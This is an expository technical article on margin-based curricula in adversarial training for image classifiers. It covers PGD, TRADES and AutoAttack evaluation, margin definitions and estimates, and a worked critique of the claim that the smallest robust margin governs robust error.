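# Margin-based curricula in adversarial training: giving priority to the smallest-margin adversarial examples

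## Adversarial training, attacks and margins

Adversarial training trains a classifier to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attack has changed slightly to make the classifier misclassify them. At each training step, the attack alters a batch of training inputs against the current model, and the model learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. Attacks do not always succeed, so the term "adversarial example" also covers an altered input that the model still classifies correctly, as long as the attack has brought it as close to an error as it could.

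The standard method treats all of these altered inputs alike. A margin-based curriculum instead estimates the margin of each input, meaning how close the model is to making an error on it or how far past that point it already is. It then gives the examples with the smallest margins more weight, more attack computation or an earlier place in training. Nearly all the research on this idea concerns image classification.

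### Logits, loss and the perturbation budget

A neural network that sorts images into $K$ classes returns $K$ numbers for each image $x$, one per class. These are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The loss is close to zero when the network puts almost all the probability on the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss.

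The attack must keep its perturbation $\delta$ within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. Most work uses the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, under which no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and ships, and the usual budget for it is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may shift by at most 8 levels. Such a shift is hard to see, but all 3,072 values in the image may shift at once.

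### The training objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, normally cross-entropy. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation with the highest loss for each image. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average. "Plain adversarial training" (plain AT) refers to this version, in which every training image has the same weight in the average. It is the baseline that a margin curriculum has to beat.

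Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

In each step, the network processes the current altered image and computes the loss. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a colour value began at 100 and is now 107, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If its gradient is positive, the step raises it to 109 and the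 projection returns it to 108.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven PGD steps of size 2 from a random point inside the budget, then updated the model's parameters once on the resulting images. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step the size of the whole budget. Danskin's theorem partly justifies training on the attack's output. It shows that, under smoothness conditions, following the parameter gradient computed at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks violate those conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the adversarial loss still falls during training.

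Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found many distinct local maxima with very similar loss values. This is fair evidence that gradient-based attacks of this kind rarely miss perturbations with much higher loss, at least on the networks they examined, though it does not rule out isolated ones. PGD also takes a lot of computation, since every step needs a forward and backward pass through the network.

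### Logit margin, robust margin and distance to the boundary

Cross-entropy depends on all the logits, whereas the predicted class depends only on which one is largest. The logit margin isolates that comparison. It is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit:

$$g(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x)$$

A positive value means a correct prediction and a negative value a wrong one. The robust margin is the smallest logit margin reachable within the budget,

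$$m(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g(x+\delta),$$

and the robust hinge, $\max(0,\, 1 - m(x))$, is a loss that grows as the robust margin falls below 1. These are the definitions that Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, use for a recent margin-based curriculum. The model classifies an image robustly exactly when $m(x) > 0$. Some papers reverse the sign and work with a "logit margin loss", for which lower is safer.

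Suppose a network with three classes receives a photograph of a cat. The table gives invented logits for the clean photograph and two perturbed versions, both within the budget.

| Version of the image | Cat | Dog | Ship | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | max(0, 1 − margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Found by a short PGD attack | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
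| Worst within the budget | 1.7 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.91 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

The robust margin is −0.3 and the robust hinge is 1.3, so the network is not robust on this photograph. A training run that relied on the short attack would record a margin of 0.2 and treat the photograph as safe. An attack can overestimate the robust margin but never underestimate it, because the robust margin is the minimum over all permitted perturbations and the attack measures the margin at only one of them.

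The cat is a near-boundary example because its robust margin is close to zero, whether positive or negative. An image with a robust margin of −6 is far from the boundary, yet its margin is lower than the cat's, and its robust hinge is 7. Lowest-margin examples, those whose robust margins are among the lowest in the set, are often far from the boundary in this way. "Small margin" can refer to either group, and which group a method favours matters.

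An image's margin also differs from its distance to the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which the two largest logits tie. The distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, so it is measured in pixel values, while the margin is measured in logits. Doubling every logit therefore doubles every margin but doesn't change any distance. For a correctly classified image, both show whether the perturbation budget is large enough to cause an error, but they can rank images differently.

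How far an attack can reduce the margin depends on how fast the logits change with the input, as Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) explain in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. If no logit can change by more than $C$ per unit of input change, the margin can fall by at most $2C\varepsilon$ within the budget $\varepsilon$, which is about 0.031 when colour values are rescaled to 0–1. For $C = 20$, the clean cat's margin of 1.5 could fall by at most 1.25, so the prediction is certain to hold. For $C = 30$, the same margin could fall by up to 1.88, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

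### TRADES

TRADES is the other training method that curriculum papers routinely build on or compare against. Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split the robust error, the share of inputs on which some permitted perturbation produces a mistake, into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. These inputs have a positive logit margin when clean and a robust margin at or below zero.

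TRADES has one loss term for each part:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x) \,\|\, f(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of softmax probabilities and CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *THAT* (2021), a paper on a related training loss, identifies it as the penalty that TRADES uses when there are more than two classes. The penalty compares the adversarial prediction with the clean prediction and does not use the true label. The weight $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write it $1/\lambda$) controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under a 20-step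 PGD attack from 49.14% to 56.61%. A method can therefore gain robustness simply by giving up clean accuracy, so a curriculum's results need to include both clean and robust accuracy.

### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. The definition includes the attack because accuracy depends on it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images. With the same parameters and a fixed attack budget, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

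A model's accuracy under a PGD attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Each successful attack produces an image that anyone can feed to the network to confirm the mistake, but where PGD fails, a better attack might still succeed. How loose the bound is can't be determined from the PGD score alone.

It can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. If a network's logits are so large that the true class gets a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD can't use it to find an adversarial example. In one CIFAR-10 network they studied, nearly every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's predictions, made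 PGD effective again. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, where a network looks robust because the attack gets no useful gradient.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a large step, halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
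- Auto-PGD on a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn. In its basic form this loss is the negative logit margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits has no effect on it.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients at all.

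An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. It was comparatively small for plain AT, where a network from Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another defence kept 89.48% under the first attack in the list but 0.00% under the full set. AutoAttack's score is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, though a tighter one, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test.

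It has since become the usual measure of robustness, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarises the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 entries at a budget of 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images.

### Two meanings of "curriculum"

When the word "curriculum" entered machine learning, it meant nearly the opposite of what it means in this line of work. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) proposed training on easy examples first and gradually adding harder ones, as schools do. Formally, their curriculum is a sequence of weightings of the training data in which no example's weight ever falls, the variety of the data increases, and all weights are equal at the end. In one small experiment, they trained a perceptron,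 a simple linear classifier, on 200 artificial examples with the largest margins first, and it made fewer errors on new data than one trained in random order.

In the broader sense, a curriculum need not go from easy to hard. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, count any sequence of reweightings as a curriculum, including those that concentrate on the hardest examples. A margin-based curriculum fits this definition because it favours small margins. Some adversarial training methods, however, keep the easy-to-hard order and begin with weak attacks.

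*When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) compared easy-first, hard-first and random orderings in ordinary training and found that they performed almost equally well under standard conditions, though easy-first had an advantage when training time was short. These results give little reason to expect much from the order alone. The experiments involved no attacks, so an argument for putting hard examples first in adversarial training has to be based on something specific to robustness.

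A curriculum can weight, select or order the training examples, and many methods combine these. Weighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor that depends on its margin. Selection uses the margin to decide which examples enter an update or receive a full attack. Ordering gives every example equal weight and changes only the point in training at which it is used.

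## Why small-margin examples are thought to decide robust error

Researchers give two main arguments for favouring small margins in adversarial training. One is that resisting attacks uses so much of a network's capacity that training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. Some experiments support this, though other results point to a different bottleneck. The other argument starts from the definition of robust error and concludes that the smallest robust margin in the training set controls that error. This argument has a gap, which five examples are enough to show.

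### Limited model capacity

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced the GAIRAT weighting method, makes the capacity argument. Under ordinary training, a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, easily fits every training image in CIFAR-10. Under plain AT with a budget of 8/255, networks of several sizes still made errors on the adversarial training images after 100 passes through the data. Adding many parameters reduced those errors only by a small factor. Larger budgets raised them sharply, and at 16/255 the ResNet-18 had trouble fitting even the clean images.

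The proposed explanation is that ordinary training only has to classify each image correctly, whereas adversarial training also has to classify every permitted perturbation of it correctly. If capacity is scarce, weighting all images equally wastes some of it on "guarded" images, which lie far from the decision boundary and are rarely misclassified under attack. The number of guarded images grows during standard adversarial training, and it jumped when the learning rate dropped after epoch 30. According to the paper, the dominance of these images causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images. The paper proposes giving more weight to "attackable" images near the boundary, which have the most influence on where the boundary lies.

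Cross-entropy already assigns a higher loss to harder images, but the paper argues that they need extra weight because of a "blocking effect". Adversarial training always uses the highest-loss perturbations, so the network learns to keep those losses from growing large. The size of the loss then becomes a poorer guide to which images matter.

Other evidence suggests that capacity does not always limit robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network that fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack. On test images it scored about 87% without an attack and only 47% with one, so it had enough capacity for the training data but its robustness failed to generalise. This is consistent with the GAIRAT experiments, since a large enough network or a long enough run can bring adversarial training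 error close to zero. But it suggests that the capacity argument applies mainly to smaller networks and shorter runs.

GAIRAT's training curves also fit the argument poorly. Compared with plain AT, the reweighted ResNet-18 made fewer errors on adversarial test images but more on adversarial training images. If reweighting had simply moved capacity to where the network needed it, more training images should have become robust. The result looks more like reduced overfitting.

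### Updates that help some images and harm others

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that training images compete with one another. It measures how a single training update moves the decision boundary relative to each image. For a correctly classified clean image, $R_i$ is the distance to the boundary, and the boundary's speed $s_i$ is the rate at which that distance changes. A positive speed means that the image is becoming safer.

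Two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, were each given one step of plain adversarial training on a batch of CIFAR-10 images. Among the images closer to the decision boundary than the budget of 8/255, 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other had negative speed, meaning the boundary was moving towards them, even though the update used those same images.

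Xu and colleagues argue that a suitable loss can protect the most exposed images. Suppose that training minimises the average of a cost $h(R_i)$ that falls as distance grows. An update that lowers this average satisfies

$$\sum_i h'(R_i)\, s_i < 0.$$

Since $h'$ is negative, the condition holds when every speed is positive, but it can also hold when gains on some images outweigh losses on others. The steeper the cost is at an image's distance, the more the other images must gain to make up for a loss there. A convex cost is steepest at the smallest distances, so the distance is least likely to shrink for the images closest to the boundary.

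This reason for prioritizing some examples does not depend on capacity. However, the measurement covers only one batch on each of two networks, and a distance lost in one step may be regained in the next. The argument also explains how to protect the most exposed images, but it assumes that they are the ones to protect.

### From the robust hinge to the smallest margin

Li and colleagues derive a reason for that choice in four steps. They use it as the basis for a curriculum in dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one.

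1. The robust risk, or expected robust error, is the probability that the robust margin is zero or below, $\Pr[m(x) \le 0]$.
2. Training can't minimise this probability directly, so Li and colleagues replace it with the average robust hinge.
3. The hinge never rises as the margin rises. In a training set with hinges $v_i = \max(0,\, 1 - m_i)$, the largest hinge therefore belongs to the example with the smallest margin:

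$$\max_i v_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \min_i m_i\right)$$

4. As long as the smallest margin is below 1, lowering the worst hinge is the same thing as raising the smallest margin.

All four steps are correct, but they don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the minimum robust margin governs robust risk. Li and colleagues call robustness a worst-case property, which is true of perturbations, since a single successful one makes an image non-robust. Across images, though, robust risk is an average in which each image counts once. They correctly take a minimum over perturbations, but they also take a minimum over training examples, where the definition uses an average.

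If the worst hinge loss on the training set is below 1, every margin is positive and robust training error is zero. Otherwise, at least one example is not robust, but the worst loss doesn't show how many. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a worst hinge loss of 5 is compatible with any robust training error from 0.002% (one image) to 100%.

Li and colleagues also worry that easy examples can dominate the average loss and draw effort away from hard ones. This can happen with some losses, but much less with the robust hinge, which is zero for every example with a margin of 1 or more, so those examples contribute nothing to its gradient.

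### A calculation with five examples

Suppose a training set has five examples with robust margins of −4.0, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 3.0. Their hinges are 5.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0. Two of the five margins are below zero, so robust error is 40%. The table shows what happens when training changes only some of the margins.

| Change in margins | Worst hinge | Average hinge | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
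| None | 5.0 | 1.46 | 40% |
| −4.0 rises to −2.0 | 3.0 | 1.06 | 40% |
| −0.2 rises to 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.38 | 20% |
| −4.0 rises to −2.0, and 0.1 falls to −0.1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 60% |

Raising the lowest margin by 2.0 greatly improves the worst hinge but does not change robust error, because the example remains misclassified. Raising the margin of −0.2 by only 0.4 halves the error and leaves the worst hinge unchanged. In the last row, the worst hinge improves while the error rises, which could easily happen in practice if updates conflict in the way Xu and colleagues observed.

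The average hinge is also an unreliable guide to robust error, because it depends on how far margins are below zero as well as on how many are. It falls by 0.40 when the lowest margin rises, which leaves the robust error unchanged, and by only 0.08 when the error halves. It is always at least as large as the robust error, since every non-robust example has a hinge of 1 or more, but a bound of 146% is not useful.

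### Near-boundary and lowest-margin examples

Papers often treat near-boundary and lowest-margin examples as the same, but the difference matters for robust error. In the calculation, the examples at −0.2 and 0.1 are near the boundary, and the one at −4.0 has the lowest margin. If every margin rose by a small amount $t$, robust error would fall by the share of examples with margins between $-t$ and zero, while examples far below zero would stay misclassified. Near-boundary examples therefore account for almost all of the change in robust error over a few updates. Those just above zero matter as much as those just below, because training can push a margin across zero as easily in either direction.

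Li and colleagues write in their abstract that "near-zero robust margins" dominate robust risk, but in the body of the paper they give that role to the smallest margins. They also describe all examples with a margin below 1 as close to the decision boundary, which would include the example at −4.0.

Measuring distance from the clean image adds to the confusion. Suppose the budget is 8 colour levels and two correctly classified images lie 1 level and 7.5 levels from the boundary. Both are vulnerable. An attack on the first can go far past the boundary, so its robust margin may be well below zero. An attack on the second only just succeeds, so its robust margin is near zero, but a rule that favours small distances gives priority to the first. Xu and colleagues use such a rule, as does GAIRAT, which estimates distance from the number of attack steps needed to cause an error. GAIRAT also gives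 large weights to images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Its objective would permit discarding those far from the boundary as outliers, but the paper does not consider outliers.

The arguments are often about examples near the boundary, but the methods give the most weight to examples with margins well below zero. That may still work if the lowest margins are easy to raise, or if raising them helps the network on new images. It can't work for examples the network has no way to learn, such as mislabelled ones.

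### When the worst example deserves priority

Outside adversarial training, researchers have compared minimising the maximum loss with minimising the average. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, defend the maximum loss for problems in which some classifier can fit every training example. Their main case is data with many typical examples and a few rare ones. The rare ones barely affect the average, so a classifier can reach a low average loss and still get them wrong, even though a few such examples may be enough to learn from. They also warn that a single outlier can make the solution meaningless. In experiments on artificial data, *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017) also found that the maximum loss worked very well when the classes were separable but was very sensitive to outliers.

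Adversarial training often falls outside the favourable case, which requires the network to fit all its adversarial training images. The networks in the GAIRAT experiments could not do this. When a network does fit them all, as Schmidt and colleagues' network did, its smallest training margin is already positive and its remaining errors are on new images.

A larger minimum margin on the training data doesn't guarantee fewer errors on new data. The best-known evidence comes from non-adversarial work on boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) reports that the arc-gv algorithm tends to reach a larger minimum margin than standard AdaBoost but has higher error on new data. *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2019) recounts the later explanation that arc-gv had been using more complex weak classifiers,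 which made the original comparison unfair. Even so, AdaBoost had larger margins on almost all the other points, and it generalised better.

Vulnerable examples deserve extra weight for a different reason if the attacker can choose which images to attack. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, point out that an attacker with access to the network can compute the margins and concentrate on the images with the smallest ones. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with plain adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 53.38% under the usual evaluation, which counts every test image equally, but only 19.78% under this kind of attack. Their margin-weighted training raised accuracy under the attack to 23.62%, but raised it under the usual evaluation by only 0.72 percentage points, to 54.10%. The argument is sound for that threat, but it justifies a different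 objective from the robust accuracy most papers report.

### Limits of convex losses

A more general result concerns replacing robust error with the hinge loss. A loss is "calibrated" to robust error if driving the loss to its minimum at each input also drives robust error to its minimum there. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) also proves a negative result for convex margin losses, and shows that two well-known non-convex losses, the sigmoid and the ramp, are not calibrated either.

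The problem appears at an input whose two possible labels are equally likely. Let $\alpha$ be the classifier's output, positive for one label and negative for the other. The expected hinge is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, 1-\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, 1+\alpha),$$

which equals 1, its minimum, for every $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the input is on the boundary, so a tiny perturbation produces an error whichever label is correct, and robust error is 100%. At $\alpha = 0.5$, with a budget too small to change the sign of the output, robust error is 50%. The hinge is the same in both cases.

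Bao and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small artificial dataset. The best linear classifier under a hinge loss left 10.4% of the points within reach of an attack, compared with 1.2% under a calibrated shifted ramp loss. In a corrected version of the paper, they add that convex losses can be calibrated when no input is close to ambiguous, which may better describe clearly labelled photographs. The objection also applies to plain AT, since cross-entropy is convex in the margin with two classes. It is a reason to measure robust error directly, but not to prefer equal weights to a curriculum.

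### The theorems cited for the claim

For the statement that the smallest margins govern robust risk, Li and colleagues cite two theoretical papers. Neither proves it.

Schmidt and colleagues prove theorems about how much data robust learning requires. In their main model, each of two classes is normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, with the two centres opposite each other. With a suitable noise level, one training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error, but the number needed for robustness to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. With too few examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half.

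The bound applies to any algorithm, so in this model no curriculum could make up for the missing data. The proof also does not rely on a few examples with very small margins. It uses one perturbation per class, which causes errors on about half of all new examples.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In its model, one feature is hard to attack and agrees with the label with probability $p$, for example 95%. Many other features are each weakly related to the label. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% clean accuracy, but an attack can reverse them all with a small shift. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. If $p$ is 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

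Tsipras and colleagues then show that adversarial training finds the robust solution, which relies on the strong feature alone and has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust. In their theorem, training minimises the average adversarial hinge loss plus a standard penalty on large weights. It succeeds by misclassifying the 5% of examples whose strong feature disagrees with the label, which are the examples with the lowest margins.

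Minimising the worst hinge loss over the same distribution would replace the solution with a classifier that ignores its input. If the classifier puts weight $w$ on the strong feature, the disagreeing examples have a hinge loss of $1 + w(1+\varepsilon)$, which is smallest at $w = 0$. Any weight on the weak features makes the worst hinge loss infinite, because normally distributed values have no upper limit.

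Li and colleagues qualify their claim in an appendix, calling their method margin-centric "in an optimization sense rather than a measurement claim". Their curriculum, they write, amounts to minimising a weighted sum of robust hinges in which a larger hinge never gets less weight than a smaller one. If all the weight went to the single worst example, this sum would become the worst hinge. They leave statistics on the robust margins, including the lower tail, to future work. Their gains in robust accuracy can't replace these statistics, because accuracy can rise while the smallest margin stays the same, as when a margin rises from −0.2 to 0.2 in the five-example calculation.

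## How to estimate a training example's margin

The exact robust margin is too hard to compute for large networks, so curricula rank images by an estimate. Some estimates require an attack, while others use only the clean image. The table shows six estimates for the cat photograph used earlier, whose true robust margin is −0.3. We assume that the short PGD attack on the cat took ten steps. $\delta$ is the perturbation at the end of the attack, and $g$ is the logit margin.

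| Score | Formula | Cat's score | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps needed to cause an error, at most $K$ | 10 out of 10 | PGD |
| Adversarial probability margin | $p_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x+\delta)$ | 0.10 | PGD |
| Natural probability margin | $p_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x)$ | 0.63 | One forward pass |
| Difference form | $p_y(x) - p_y(x+\delta^{(\kappa)})$ | 0.28 | PGD and one forward pass |
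| Logit margin after PGD | $g(x+\delta)$ | 0.2 | PGD |
| Clean logit margin | $g(x)$ | 1.5 | One forward pass |

A low score should indicate a vulnerable image. The cat image is vulnerable, but the attack on it failed, so it gets the highest possible step count, the same as the safest images. Its adversarial probability margin and its logit margin after PGD are also too high, but they still place it near the boundary.

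The attack takes most of the computation. If a method trains on an adversarial version of every image anyway, a score from the end of the attack adds almost no computation. A clean score adds slightly more, because PGD with a random start never runs the network on the unaltered image. Clean scores save time when they are used to choose which images to attack. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) uses the clean logit margin this way and runs PGD on only a quarter of each batch.

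### Step counts

The step count comes from *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. The algorithm starts at the clean image with a count of zero. Before each PGD step, it checks the network's prediction and adds one to the count if the prediction is still correct. With the usual ten steps, an image that the network misclassifies without any attack normally scores 0, and an image that it classifies correctly throughout the attack scores 10. PGD computes these predictions anyway, so the count adds almost no computation.

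GAIRAT treats the step count multiplied by the step size as an approximate distance to the decision boundary. At 2 colour levels per step, a count of 3 would mean a distance of 6 levels. This can only work for small counts, because four steps in the same direction take a colour value to the limit of 8 levels. Above four, the count reflects how long the attack searched within that limit rather than a distance.

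*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes two criticisms of the step count. One is that it takes few values, only 11 for a ten-step attack. Every image that survives such an attack scores 10, whether it is safe or would fail under a slightly better attack. GAIRAT's algorithm also makes its last check before the last step, so an image that fails at step ten scores 10 as well.

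Their other criticism is that the count depends on the path the attack takes. They show an image on which 50-step PGD stops making progress at about step 14 and never causes an error, so the image gets a count of 50 and looks as safe as possible. With the same network and budget, a stronger version of PGD that uses momentum and searches for the best step size follows a very similar path but keeps going and causes an error at step 15, which shows that the image is vulnerable. Counting the stronger attack's steps instead would not solve the problem, because those steps vary in length.

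### Probability margins

Wang and colleagues base their weighting method, MAIL, on the probability margin instead of the count. This margin is the softmax probability of the true class minus the largest other probability. It can be computed on the clean image (the natural form) or on the image at the end of the PGD run (the adversarial form).

They describe these scores as path-independent, meaning the score depends on where the attack ends and not on how many steps it took. But where the attack ends depends on its path, so the adversarial probability margin is also too high if PGD gets stuck. The advantage is that an image doesn't automatically get the safest score when PGD gets stuck on it. If the attack has brought the image close to the boundary, its margin will be close to zero.

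The difference form is less convincing. It measures how far the true class's probability falls by the time the attack first succeeds, or by the end of the attack if it never does. For images the attack can break, a large fall means they started far from the boundary. But a very robust image may drop only from 0.95 to 0.93, and its score of 0.02 would mark it as extremely vulnerable. Wang and colleagues' experiments concentrate on the other two forms.

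Probability margins and logit margins are closely related. If $k$ is the strongest wrong class, the definition of softmax gives

$$p_y - p_k = (p_y + p_k)\,\tanh\left(\frac{g}{2}\right).$$

The two margins therefore always have the same sign, but the probability margin changes little once the logit margin is far from zero. With two classes, logit margins of −5 and −10 become nearly equal probability margins of −0.987 and −0.9999, while their hinge losses are 6 and 11. A curriculum based on probability margins is therefore less likely to be dominated by a few badly misclassified examples. The factor $p_y + p_k$ can also change the ranking, because it pulls the probability margin towards zero when the network gives a lot of probability to classes other than $y$ and $k$.

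Wang and colleagues use probabilities because, they argue, typical logit margins may differ greatly between classes, which makes images from different classes hard to compare. They tested this by adding each kind of margin to TRADES on CIFAR-10. Raw logit margins gave 49.20% accuracy under AutoAttack and 80.44% on clean images, while probability margins gave 50.60% and 81.84%. Some of the gap may come from the function that turns margins into weights, since settings that suit scores between −1 and 1 may not suit raw logits.

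### Step counts and probability margins compared

Wang and colleagues also compared step counts with probability margins, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaging five runs. The PGD column is for a 100-step attack.

| Training method | Score used for weights | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | Step count | 82.26% | 54.14% | 36.32% |
| AT | Natural probability margin | 82.50% | 55.00% | 44.25% |
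| AT | Adversarial probability margin | 83.15% | 55.25% | 44.10% |
| TRADES | Step count | 78.52% | 51.67% | 44.40% |
| TRADES | Natural probability margin | 82.71% | 52.37% | 49.52% |
| TRADES | Adversarial probability margin | 80.49% | 53.67% | 50.60% |

Using adversarial probability margins instead of step counts raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.8 percentage points with AT and 6.2 with TRADES, but raised accuracy under PGD by only 1.1 and 2.0 points. With MART, a training method that treats misclassified images differently, AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 46.00% to 47.20%.

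The step-count runs in this comparison used GAIRAT's weight function and the others used MAIL's, so the difference may come partly from the weight function rather than the score. Beating step counts also doesn't show much, since plain AT with equal weights reached 44.90% in the same paper, slightly more than either probability margin achieved with AT.

The natural form did almost as well as the adversarial form. With AT, the difference between them was within the variation between runs. With TRADES, the adversarial form was about one point better under AutoAttack but two points worse on clean images. Information from the attack therefore added little to the score in these experiments, which is encouraging for methods that avoid the attack.

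### Why a logit margin is not a distance

Logit margins and distances can rank images differently because the margin falls faster near some images than near others. Suppose two images both have a clean margin of 1.0. Near the first, the margin can fall by 20 per unit of input change, so the boundary is 0.05 away, or about 13 colour levels. Near the second, it can fall by 50 per unit, so the boundary is 0.02 away, or about 5 levels. An attack with a budget of 8 levels can break only the second image. A third image with twice the margin, 2.0, is also about 5 levels from the boundary if its margin can fall by 100 per unit.

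The bound from Kanai and colleagues, described earlier, accounts for this by using the Lipschitz constant of each logit, the fastest rate at which that logit can change with the input. They call an image "potentially misclassified" if the bound can't rule out a successful attack.

Lipschitz constants are very hard to compute for deep networks, so Kanai and colleagues use gradients at the image instead. They add up the absolute values of a logit's gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit would change if every colour value moved in the most damaging direction. This rate can't exceed the Lipschitz constant but may be well below it, so it can flag potentially misclassified images but can't prove that an image is safe. It would also be slow to compute as a training score, because it needs a backward pass for each class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it would take as many backward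 passes as a ten-step attack.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) explains that even an exact Lipschitz constant would not guarantee that logit margins rank images by their distance from the decision boundary. The constant limits how large a margin can be at a given distance, but not how small. If the margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, an image 0.02 from the boundary could have a margin of 0.2 while an image 0.05 away has a margin of only 0.1.

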